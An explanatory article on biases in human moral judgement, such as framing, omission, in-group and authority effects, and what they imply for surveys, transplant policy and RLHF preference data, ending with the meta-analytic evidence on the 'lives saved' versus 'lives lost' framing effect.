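# Biases in human moral judgement and what they mean for eliciting human values

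## What moral judgements are collected for, and how a bias is measured

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, a policy or an outcome is right, wrong, better or worse. In value elicitation, governments, researchers and companies collect thousands of these verdicts to find out what people value. But verdicts can also shift with things that most people would call morally irrelevant, such as the wording of the question, which option is already in place, the race of the people affected or what an expert thinks. Psychologists call a consistent shift of this kind a bias. They have studied these biases for decades, mostly with short written scenarios, and the subject gained practical relevance when AI companies began to train their systems on human judgements.

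*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project of the AI company OpenAI, gives an example of what those companies ask of people. It showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries invented messages to a chatbot. In one, a manager writes that women are too emotional for leadership roles and asks how to avoid hiring them without risking a lawsuit. Suppose a rater sees two answers, one explaining what the law allows an employer to do and another warning that the plan is discrimination and disputing the premise. No fact settles which is better, and people can want opposite things. The criteria that participants rated for this message include both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that does not scold.

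In a study by Hitzig and colleagues, each participant ranked four answers. Raters who produce training data often have a smaller task, choosing between two answers with one click. The choice becomes a label that a model later learns from. A bare label doesn't record the rater's reasons, so it is the same whether a turn of phrase or a considered view about discrimination decided the choice.

### Where the judgements go

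Opinion surveys are the oldest use of collected moral judgements. Polling organisations ask people whether abortion or assisted dying is acceptable, and legislators and journalists treat the percentages as a measure of public values.

Some moral judgements are collected to inform rules that affect who lives. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network writes the policies for allocating donated kidneys. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for the network, describes how it gathered opinion on new kidney and pancreas rules in the winter of 2022. Participants compared two attributes of transplant candidates and decided which should count for more, all else being equal. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports the kidney answers, including comparisons involving medical urgency. Weights of this kind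 are used in allocation formulas. Lungs, for example, have been allocated by a points score since 2023, and in the version described in HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, expected one-year survival on the waiting list accounts for 25 per cent of the available points.

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff compared public rankings of AI answers with the company's rules, called the Model Spec, and revised parts of the Spec in response.

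The largest volume of judgements probably goes into preference data, which are training records of which AI answers people chose or how they rated them. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods, explains that developers use preferences where no correct answer exists. A model can learn sums or coding from correct answers because a program can check them, but moral questions belong to the group without correct answers. Developers still collect preferences for current systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers who help improve its models.

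Researchers ask participants for different kinds of judgement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk with AI models, partly about their values and about issues that are controversial where they live. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers can later derive a ranking from these scores, but not the scores from a ranking.

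### How a choice between two answers trains a model

Preference data is usually used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to give answers that human raters prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) documented an early version at Anthropic in detail. It has four steps.

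1. Compare. A paid rater chats with a model and at each turn sees two possible answers. The rater picks the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate exercise meant to expose bad behaviour, the more harmful one.
2. Record. The researchers store the choice. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences. Every remaining choice became a yes-or-no label of equal weight.
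3. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a conversation with an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose tend to get the higher numbers, and until the gap between two numbers predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other (the Bradley-Terry formula links the two).
4. Train. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

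In the fourth step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, so no person needs to read them. The questions are ones that none of the raters saw, so anything that consistently biased their choices can become part of what the assistant learns to aim for.

Bai and colleagues left their raters to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller set of carefully checked labels, though at one point about 20 people had supplied some 80 per cent of the data. Other developers give raters long instructions, which remove some guesswork but add an influence that all raters share. Both approaches resemble an opinion poll, and *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is in part survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgements,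 and that developers should meet that field's standards.

### Bias and noise

How accurate a crowd's combined judgement can be depends on the kind of error its members make. Bias shifts judgements in a consistent direction, while noise is variation with no consistent direction, as when one rater is tired, another misreads a line and a third is in a generous mood. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the built-in assumptions of RLHF that combining raters' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. This assumption holds when the errors are noise, but not when they are bias.

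A made-up example shows why averaging does not remove bias. Suppose people rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 100, and the whole population would average 50 under a neutral description. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose also that a loaded word in the question raises every answer by 5 points. The noise in an average of *n* answers is 20/√*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows, but the bias stays at 5. The typical error of the average combines the two as √(5² + 20²/*n*).

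| Respondents | Noise left in the average | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.0 |

A pollster who finds an average of 55 among 25 respondents would report a margin of about 8 points either way, which includes the neutral figure of 50. With 10,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to 0.4 and excludes 50. The estimate is barely more accurate, but the pollster would have much more misplaced confidence in it.

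Most of the relevant research covers four biases. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same options in different words. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. The related omission bias is judging harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting, again without justification. In-group bias is giving more weight to people because they belong to one's own group. Deference to authority is adopting or acting on a verdict because of who gave it rather than the reasons for it.

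Averaging responses affects in-group bias a little differently from other biases. In-group biases cancel out if half the respondents favour one group and half favour the other equally strongly, but not if most respondents come from one group. How much bias remains in the average therefore depends on the make-up of the sample.

### Two versions, two groups

Researchers cannot detect a bias from answers to a single question, however many they collect, because they have no neutral answer to compare them with. The standard remedy is an experiment that compares answers to two versions of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a familiar pair of phrases that carry the same information, "a 90 per cent survival rate" and "a 10 per cent mortality rate". To test whether the choice of phrase affects moral judgements, a researcher could write two versions of a short case about whether a hospital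 should offer a risky operation, identical except for the phrase, and randomly assign each participant to one of them.

Psychologists call this a between-subjects design. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, measured or not. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the phrase caused the difference. This works only if the two versions differ in a single feature. If the mortality version were also longer, or named a different disease, the researcher could not tell which change was responsible. Kirk and colleagues took similar precautions when collecting preference data. They instructed their AI models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, and they hid the slider's number from participants so that one score would not anchor the next.

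The alternative is a within-subjects design, in which the same person judges both versions. Differences between people then don't affect the comparison, so the study needs fewer participants. The researcher can also see whose judgement changed, which a comparison of two group averages cannot show. But someone who has just judged the survival version may recognise the mortality version, work out the purpose of the study and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent. Researchers can put days between the versions, hide them among other questions, or vary which comes first, but none of these removes the problem entirely. A small shift may therefore mean that the feature has little influence, or only that participants guessed the study's purpose.

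That transparency is useful for some purposes. A person who sees both versions side by side and says they deserve the same verdict has told the researcher that the difference should not count. An experiment with two separate groups shows only that a feature moved the verdicts. It doesn't show which version brought out the better judgement, or whether the shift was a mistake at all, which is a matter for argument.

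Most preference data come from neither design. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and varied wordings needed to check for bias.

### How large is a shift?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size. The most common, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread within a group. If one group averages 60 on a 100-point scale, the other averages 55, and the standard deviation is 25, then *d* is 5/25, or 0.2. A close variant, *g*, adds a slight correction for small samples.

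Many moral questions have only two answers, and there a percentage is easier to grasp. The usual conversion imagines that each person has a degree of approval somewhere on a continuous scale and says yes above a certain point. If those degrees follow a logistic curve, which looks much like the familiar bell curve, then a shift of *d* standard deviations multiplies the odds of a yes by a fixed amount:

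odds ratio = exp(*d* × π/√3)

The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, and the odds ratio compares the two groups' odds. The documentation for *d_to_r*, a function in the statistical language R, also gives this relation as an approximation, in which the logarithm of the odds ratio is *d* times π/√3, or about 1.81. A *d* of 0.2 therefore gives an odds ratio of exp(0.363), or about 1.44. The equivalent difference in percentage points depends on the initial share who say yes.

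| *d* | Odds ratio | Two groups centred on an even split | Starting from 10 per cent yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 45 against 55 per cent | rises to 14 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2.48 | 39 against 61 per cent | rises to 22 per cent |
| 0.8 | 4.27 | 33 against 67 per cent | rises to 32 per cent |

An effect of 0.2 is conventionally called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen. But even a small effect can reverse a majority. A shift of 0.2 changes little on a question that nearly everyone answers alike, but it moves support from about 45 per cent to 55 on an evenly contested one. Adding raters then makes the biased verdict more likely. If each rater has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the answer that only 45 per cent would choose without the bias, the majority chooses that answer 63 per cent of the time in a panel of 11, about 84 per cent of the time in a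 panel of 101, and almost always in a panel of 1,001.

Small effects are also hard to detect. A between-subjects experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with 64 for a *d* of 0.5. Researchers therefore pool studies in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes from many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The average is more stable than any single result, and the spread of results around it shows whether the effect varies across settings.

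A meta-analysis can only include the results its authors can find. The published record tends to overstate effects because journals have long preferred striking findings to null ones and researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. This is called publication bias. Statistical corrections help somewhat, but a large replication is usually a better guide than a corrected meta-analysis if the researchers register their plan before collecting data and publish whatever they find.

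## Arguments about when a pattern in moral judgement is an error

Moral verdicts should change when something relevant changes, so an experiment that finds a shift in verdicts does not establish a bias without an argument that the shift is an error. Philosophers have developed two such arguments. The consistency argument is that someone who gives opposite verdicts on the same act must be wrong at least once. The irrelevant-cause argument is that we have reason to doubt any verdict produced by a morally irrelevant factor.

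### The consistency argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published the best-known version of the argument in 2008. It concerns moral intuitions, which are beliefs about right and wrong that people hold immediately and confidently. Its five steps, quoted in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014), amount to the following.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they are not justified in holding them unless they can confirm them by inference.
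2. Intuitions that are open to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are open to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that.
5. So in those circumstances, people are not justified in their moral intuitions without confirmation by inference.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Demaree-Cotton explains it with a runaway trolley heading towards five workmen, where pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track and kill one person. People are more likely to favour pulling the lever when the wording is about saving the five than when it is about killing the one, although both versions make clear that five will live and one will die. Someone who reads the "kill" version and judges that pulling the lever is wrong is committed to the same verdict if a narrator with a Scottish accent tells the story, because an accent cannot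 change what is right. Switching from "kill" to "save" cannot change what is right either, so if that person would have approved of pulling the lever in the "save" version, one of the two verdicts is false.

One can estimate how much error there is in a set of moral verdicts without knowing which verdicts are false. Demaree-Cotton imagines an experiment in which 90 per cent of people call an act right under one wording and 20 per cent do under another. If the act is right, 10 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second are mistaken, an average of 45 per cent. If the act is wrong, the figures are 90 and 20 per cent, an average of 55 per cent. Either way, at least 45 per cent of the verdicts are false, and Sinnott-Armstrong gives that level as an example of too much error for a belief to be justified.

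The wording causes only part of that error. On the simplest reading, 20 per cent of people would call the act right under either wording, 10 per cent would call it wrong under either, and 70 per cent would give whichever answer the wording favours. Each person in that 70 per cent is mistaken under one of the two wordings, so the wording contributes an average of 35 percentage points of error and ordinary disagreement contributes the rest. This reading assumes that nobody switches in the opposite direction to the one the wording favours, which a comparison of two separate groups can't check. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot accurately estimate how far framing affects moral judgement.

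The argument also requires verdicts that contradict each other. Rating an act's wrongness 60 out of 100 under one wording and 55 under another is not a contradiction in the way that calling it both "wrong" and "not wrong" is. Andow nevertheless argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that effects on the strength of an intuition need to be taken into account even if the verdict itself is fairly stable. That seems right for value elicitation, where researchers often want to measure the rating itself.

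Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from any others. The view is appealing because most people are certain that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong, but would struggle to name a more basic belief that supports this. His argument does not imply that this belief is false, or that there are no moral truths, and people can keep any intuition that they can support on independent grounds. But such grounds may be scarce. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, point out that by Sinnott-Armstrong's own account everyday moral reasoning could not begin without intuitions, so whatever confirms one intuition is likely to rest on another.

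Critics mostly accept that framing effects exist but deny that so much follows from them. Demaree-Cotton replies that the argument requires framing to be likely to decide a verdict, not merely able to influence it, and that the measured effects are mostly too small for that. In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong restated the argument with an analogy, which Hermann (2017) describes and criticises in *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*. Suppose that 60 per cent of the wine sold in California comes from California. Someone who knows nothing else about a glass of wine bought there should think it 60 per cent likely to be Californian. Similarly, Sinnott-Armstrong argues, someone who knows that a large share of moral beliefs are false should assign that chance of error to each of their own, unless they have evidence that a belief belongs to a safer class. Anyone with such evidence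 can support the belief by inference, so he concludes that intuitionism fails either way.

Hermann objects that the experiments show at most what can interfere with true moral beliefs, not how many moral beliefs are false. She also finds it odd, except in unusual circumstances, to treat one's own moral convictions as if they were drawn at random from a barrel. In one of her examples, hypnotised participants felt a flash of disgust at an ordinary word such as "often" and then judged stories that contained it. A participant who learned of the hypnosis would have good reason to doubt those verdicts. Evidence that wording sways people on trolley cases gives much less reason to doubt that killing for fun is wrong. In *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, Ballantyne and Thurow (2013) instead criticise the argument from these experiments for a dubious assumption about what it takes to defeat the justification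 for a belief.

If a respondent regards two descriptions as morally equivalent but gives them opposite verdicts, the two answers can't both accurately report what that respondent values. A pollster eliciting values needs only this modest part of the argument, and can stay neutral on intuitionism and on whether moral truths exist.

### The irrelevant-cause argument

Most respondents answer a question only once, so they have no chance to contradict themselves, but the irrelevant-cause argument can apply to a single verdict. Kumar and May give its general form: a belief rests mainly on some process, that process is defective, and so the belief is unjustified. Philosophers call this debunking. It removes a person's reason for a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true.

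Kumar and May's clearest case is race. Research on implicit bias finds that people associate negative words more easily with African American faces than with white faces. Psychologists might discover that these associations influence judgements about how much blame a defendant deserves. Race alone has no bearing on blame, so the discovery would undermine those judgements, even if people then defended them with "colour-blind" principles.

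An experiment can show that race affected a verdict, but the argument that this was an error also needs the premise that race should not have affected it, which is a moral judgement. Kumar and May accept this and propose that the moral premise must be more plausible than the beliefs it is used to challenge. The premise that race is irrelevant to blame easily meets this standard.

Some premises about which factors are morally irrelevant are disputed. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer used the argument against deontological intuitions, which forbid some acts even when those acts would have the best results. For example, most people think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Greene and Singer contend that such verdicts respond to how "up close and personal" the harm is, which they consider morally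 irrelevant. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that brain scans and reaction times contribute nothing to the conclusion, which depends on an intuition about what matters morally that Greene and Singer reached by reflection. Their opponents have intuitions too. A deontologist can answer that consequentialist verdicts, which weigh only outcomes, ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the one and the five are separate people.

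Berker also doubts that anyone has correctly identified the cause. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Pushing the turntable saves them but rams it into a bystander, who dies. The harm is close and physical, yet Kamm judges the push permissible. So the feature that separates this case from the footbridge case may be subtler than closeness, and it may look morally relevant once someone identifies it.

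Researchers often describe moral intuitions as heuristics, quick rules that work well in most cases and give wrong answers in others. Berker notes that in problems of logic and probability, researchers usually know the right answer and can see when a rule fails. In ethics, however, people disagree about what the right answer is. Calling a pattern "omission bias" likewise risks assuming that it is an error.

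Kumar and May argue that it is difficult to debunk a large class of moral beliefs, because the influences that shape such a class heavily are hard to call defective, while clearly defective influences, such as the order of the questions, usually have only a small effect. They recommend choosing narrow targets and combining debunking with the consistency argument, which shows that people treat two cases differently but can offer no relevant difference between them. In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, Demaree-Cotton questions the assumption that a belief which depends on an irrelevant factor must come from a defective process. For example, the order in which someone reads two cases is irrelevant to the second case, but reading the first may draw attention to a consideration that the reader would otherwise have missed.

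The philosopher Peter Königs, quoted in the lecture slides *quick objections*, calls such uses of experiments "at worst counterproductive and at best helpful but not game-changing". The reasoning is that the argument works only for someone who already trusts general judgements ("race does not affect blame") over verdicts on particular cases, and that person had little use for the case verdicts anyway. People who collect preference data differ because they collect verdicts on particular cases.

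### Wording, inaction, loyalty and authority

Wording effects are the clearest case of error. They count as errors under both arguments, because few people would defend the principle that an act becomes permissible when someone describes it as saving rather than killing. But some edits to a scenario change more than its wording. Several experiments replaced a fictional agent, "Jim" or "John", with "you", and Sinnott-Armstrong counts the agent's identity among the irrelevant factors. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know a great deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's, and some of that knowledge bears on what the agent ought to do.

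It is much harder to say whether people are making an error when they judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. Killing someone and letting someone die are different events rather than two descriptions of one event, so different verdicts on them are contradictory only if the difference doesn't matter morally. Demaree-Cotton tabulates results from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who asked participants whether saving several people by killing one is morally worse than saving them by letting one die. Between 44 and 59 per cent agreed in every group, including 56 per cent of philosophers with doctorates in ethics. Those who agree are applying a principle when they judge action more harshly. Someone who rejects the principle but still judges action more harshly is inconsistent by their own standard. The same set of answers can therefore reflect a value in about half the respondents and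 a bias in some of the others, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask about the principle as well as the cases. Answers about the principle are not fully reliable either, because among participants who were not academics, support for it fell from 52 to 44 per cent when the preceding cases came in a different order.

A preference for existing arrangements can also be reasonable. People make plans around the rules they have, and change has drawbacks and risks. One way to press a person for such reasons is to ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, which is known as the reversal test.

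Whether in-group bias is an error depends on the group. Almost nobody defends racial favouritism in public, but most people think they owe more to friends and family than to strangers. Loyalty to fellow citizens falls somewhere between the two. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, also in Demaree-Cotton's table, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect. The lie was rated as worse if the buyer was a friend by 66 or 88 per cent of participants, depending on the order of the cases. A useful check is whether a person would allow others the same partiality. Parents who put their own children first usually accept that other parents will do the same. Someone who wants leniency only for their own side is not applying a principle of loyalty.

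*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes reasons to believe from reasons to act, which helps identify when deference to authority is an error. An expert who is likely to be right gives people a reason to believe something. A legitimate authority gives them a reason to act because of who it is, even if they think it is mistaken. Philosophers have traced such authority to consent, fairness, democratic representation and the good results of having someone in charge. A citizen can therefore obey a law out of respect for the legislature and still judge the law unjust. Deference looks like an error when the citizen concludes that a law is right because parliament passed it, with no reason to think that parliament judges well. Surveys that ask whether a policy is "acceptable" may mix answers about whether the policy is right with answers about whether people should comply with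 it.

### Preferences made while answering

An answer can distort what a person values only if the person already has a value to distort, and often they may not. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed evidence that people may construct many of their preferences while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient. He illustrates the idea with a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them". Another umpire says he calls them as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that a value, like a body temperature, is already there and can be misread.

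Theories of rational choice assume that preferences stay the same across equivalent descriptions of the options (description invariance) and equivalent ways of asking about them (procedure invariance). Framing effects violate description invariance, while Slovic's main evidence concerns procedure invariance. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared a bet with a high chance of a modest win against one with a low chance of a large win. Among those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent demanded a higher price to give up the riskier one, so their preference depended on whether they were choosing a bet or pricing it.

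A study of road safety programmes found the same kind of reversal. Participants compared a programme that saved more lives, at a higher cost per life, with a cheaper one that saved fewer. When they chose directly, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would choose the programme that saved more lives. The researchers suggested that people making a choice look for the most important attribute because it gives them a reason that is easy to defend, while people filling in a number have to trade lives against money. If so, raters choosing between two AI answers may give more weight to whatever quality stands out than they would if they had to trade one quality against another, though the data don't show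 which weighting is correct.

Slovic applied his account of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgery and environmental policy, rather than to every choice. Economists found the preference reversals hard to eliminate, though two teams succeeded with markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have revealed stable preferences the gamblers already had, or it may have created them. Moral surveys don't provide the feedback or penalties used in those markets.

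If people have no value before they are asked for it, "bias" can't mean distance from that value, but it could still mean a fault in the procedure. Slovic writes that the truth lies in the process, not its outcome, and he endorses comparing survey designers to architects who help people build a defensible view, rather than archaeologists who dig one up. On this view, an answer is biased if the respondent could not defend the process that produced it, for example because the process presented only half of the relevant considerations.

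A second meaning of bias depends on what makes an answer vary. Ghafouri and colleagues treat constructed preferences in rating data as a weak signal. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 75 per cent of contexts because different contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind, then a weak preference for A is a fair summary. They distinguish this case from answers with no preference behind them and from variation that follows surface wording or order of presentation, which a model should not learn. Slovic's challenge does not rule out this definition of bias, but the definition has the same problem as the irrelevant-cause argument, because someone has to decide which considerations are legitimate.

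### What a rater's answer is for

Who should decide whether a pattern is an error depends on why the raters were asked for their judgements. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles that raters can play in RLHF.

Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne's example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. A rater in this role makes a mistake when their answer differs from what the designers would have said, and the designers may overrule any answer they dislike.

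Raters may instead provide evidence, which designers have reason to heed even when they disagree with it. Coyne puts Anthropic's early study in this category, partly because the researchers did not select raters for agreement. Evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. A majority vote may help when raters disagree about a dose, because the disagreement suggests that somebody is wrong. But disagreement about whether a word is offensive is part of the finding, and designers lose it if they keep only the majority label.

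Finally, raters may have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers to some degree. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority. A group might gain it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound. Its members would then be deciding what the system should do, so they would not need to discover a correct answer.

The same pattern in the data can be harmless or seriously damaging depending on the role it plays, as the following table shows for the biases discussed above.

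| Pattern in the answers | Extending the designers' judgement | Evidence about moral facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts follow a loaded word | Error, if it pulls raters from the designers' view | Error | Misreports opinion | Gives the question's writer part of the decision |
| Raters judge harmful action more harshly than equally harmful inaction | Error only if the designers reject the distinction | Error only if the distinction is irrelevant | A finding | A decision to respect |
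| Raters favour their own group | Error if the designers want impartiality | Error where membership is irrelevant | A finding if the sample matches the public | Unfair if the sample leaves groups out |
| Raters adopt the designers' view | The aim | Adds no independent evidence | Misreports opinion | Destroys the independence that authority requires |

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role for each kind of question: evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, authority for political controversies, and mostly extension for matters of style. Actual projects often mix roles that conflict. Anthropic's researchers, for example, discussed hard cases with their raters in a shared chat channel, which made the raters' views less independent. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the instructions did not specify whether to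 judge harmlessness by company policy, the rater's conscience or community standards. Coyne suggests that such gaps may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If one rater applies the policy and another follows conscience, they are answering different questions, and a researcher who later finds a consistent slant in the data has no single standard for calling it a bias.

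## Experiments that change the wording: lives saved and lives lost

People choose differently between plans to fight an epidemic when the plans are described by how many people will survive instead of how many will die, though few would say that the wording makes a plan better or worse. Psychologists have shown this effect in hundreds of papers. Most of the experiments are based on one problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman gave the problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia.

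### The disease problem

The students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. They chose between two programmes for fighting it, with instructions to treat the scientific estimates as exact. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| | Worded as lives saved | Worded as deaths |
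|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | A: 200 people will be saved (72 per cent chose it) | C: 400 people will die (22 per cent) |
| Gamble | B: a one-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-in-three chance that nobody will (28 per cent) | D: a one-in-three chance that nobody will die, and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will (78 per cent) |

If 400 of the 600 die, 200 survive, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are the same gamble, and its average result equals the certain one:

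- survivors: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200
- deaths: (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400

One person may want to be sure of 200 survivors, and another may think a chance of saving everyone is worth the risk. But someone who prefers A to B has the same reason to prefer C to D. The figures imply that half the students would choose the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as lives lost, assuming nobody does the reverse. Another 22 per cent would choose the certain programme under both descriptions, and 28 per cent would gamble under both. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

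The students said which programme they favoured, which is not quite a moral verdict. In *Moral judgments of risky choices*, Parkinson and Byrne (2017) instead asked 207 people online to rate how morally acceptable each programme was, from 1 to 5. People rated the certain programme as much more acceptable when the text described lives saved than when it described deaths, a difference of nearly one standard deviation (*d* of about 0.96). Ratings of the gamble did not change reliably. The participants then judged a fictional decision-maker, John, who had picked one of the programmes. They gave him more praise for a good outcome if he had made the choice that the wording he saw usually favours, and more blame for a bad outcome if he had made the other choice.

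### Counting from a different starting point

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Standard economic theory assumes that people value final outcomes, here the number of people alive at the end. In prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, an outcome they treat as neutral. The wording of the disease problem shifts that point. "Saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests starting with everyone alive, so each death is a loss.

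The theory adds that each further gain counts for a little less than the one before, as does each further loss. For example, the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. We can illustrate the consequence by treating the value of a gain or loss as the square root of its size, though this curve is not fitted to data.

- Worded as lives saved: the certain programme is worth √200, or 14.1. The gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, or 8.2. The certain programme is better.
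- Worded as deaths: the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20. The gamble is worth 2/3 × −√600, or −16.3. The gamble is better.

The same flattening curve therefore makes people cautious about gains and willing to take risks over losses. Saving the last 400 people is worth less than twice as much to them as saving the first 200, so it seems a poor reason to gamble. The last 200 deaths add relatively little to the horror of the first 400, so risking them seems worthwhile. Someone who always counted survivors would choose the certain programme under both wordings.

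The reversal does not depend on loss aversion, prospect theory's claim that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Doubling both loss figures above gives −40 and −32.7, so the gamble still comes out ahead. The theory also holds that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should. This adds to the effect of the curve by making a chance of saving everyone less attractive and a chance of losing everyone less frightening.

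Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, calls this the dominant explanation but identifies weaknesses in it. For example, the calculation gives a value of zero to the outcome in which nobody is saved, and he cites evidence that this is unrealistic. He also observes that about a quarter of the participants in each original group did not choose as the theory predicts, and that "hardly anybody" seems to mind this failure.

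If prospect theory is broadly right, a pollster has no obviously neutral wording. The pollster can describe outcomes as lives saved, compared with 600 deaths, or as lives lost, compared with no deaths, and neither baseline is the correct one. The theory also gives no way to tell which of the two answers reveals what the respondent values.

### Pooling the experiments

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the published experiments on positive and negative wordings of moral questions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument against moral intuitions depends on such effects being large, was on the team. They found 3,613 articles and kept 109, with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. An experiment qualified if the two versions of its question had the same expected outcome and concerned a recognised moral topic, such as death, theft,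 lying or unequal treatment.

Experiments that gave each wording to a different group had an average effect of *d* = 0.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). McDonald and colleagues found no reliable difference between students (0.52) and other people (0.46), or between studies run online and in person (both 0.50). Questions about life and death had slightly larger effects than other questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The original disease problem had a reliably larger effect (0.55) than all other scenarios (0.46).

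That last comparison makes the effect look more general than the evidence supports. Of its 243 results, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from close variants that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. The variants averaged 0.53. By rough arithmetic, the remaining 36 averaged only about 0.3, though the exact figure depends on how the statistical model weighted the results. Most of what psychologists know about positive and negative wording in moral questions comes from problems that offer a choice between a certain rescue and a gamble.

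The experiments' results also varied by more than chance would produce. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.32, so if they follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. Tversky and Kahneman's own result converts to a *d* of about 1.2, which is just above that range and more than twice the average for later uses of their problem.

McDonald and colleagues found signs of publication bias too. Small experiments give erratic results, which should scatter evenly around the true effect. In the published record, small experiments with weak effects were scarce, and many results lay just past the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers applied a correction called trim-and-fill, which sets aside the unmatched small studies with strong effects, finds the centre of the rest, then restores those studies and adds an imaginary mirror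 image of each on the weak side. This added 93 imaginary results and lowered the average effect to 0.22.

The table converts these figures into the share of people who would choose the certain option under each wording if opinion were evenly balanced between the two.

| Estimate | *d* | "Saved" against "die" |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's result | 1.2 | 75 against 25 per cent |
| Original problem, all experiments | 0.55 | 62 against 38 per cent |
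| All other scenarios | 0.46 | 60 against 40 per cent |
| All experiments together | 0.50 | 61 against 39 per cent |
| All experiments, corrected | 0.22 | 55 against 45 per cent |

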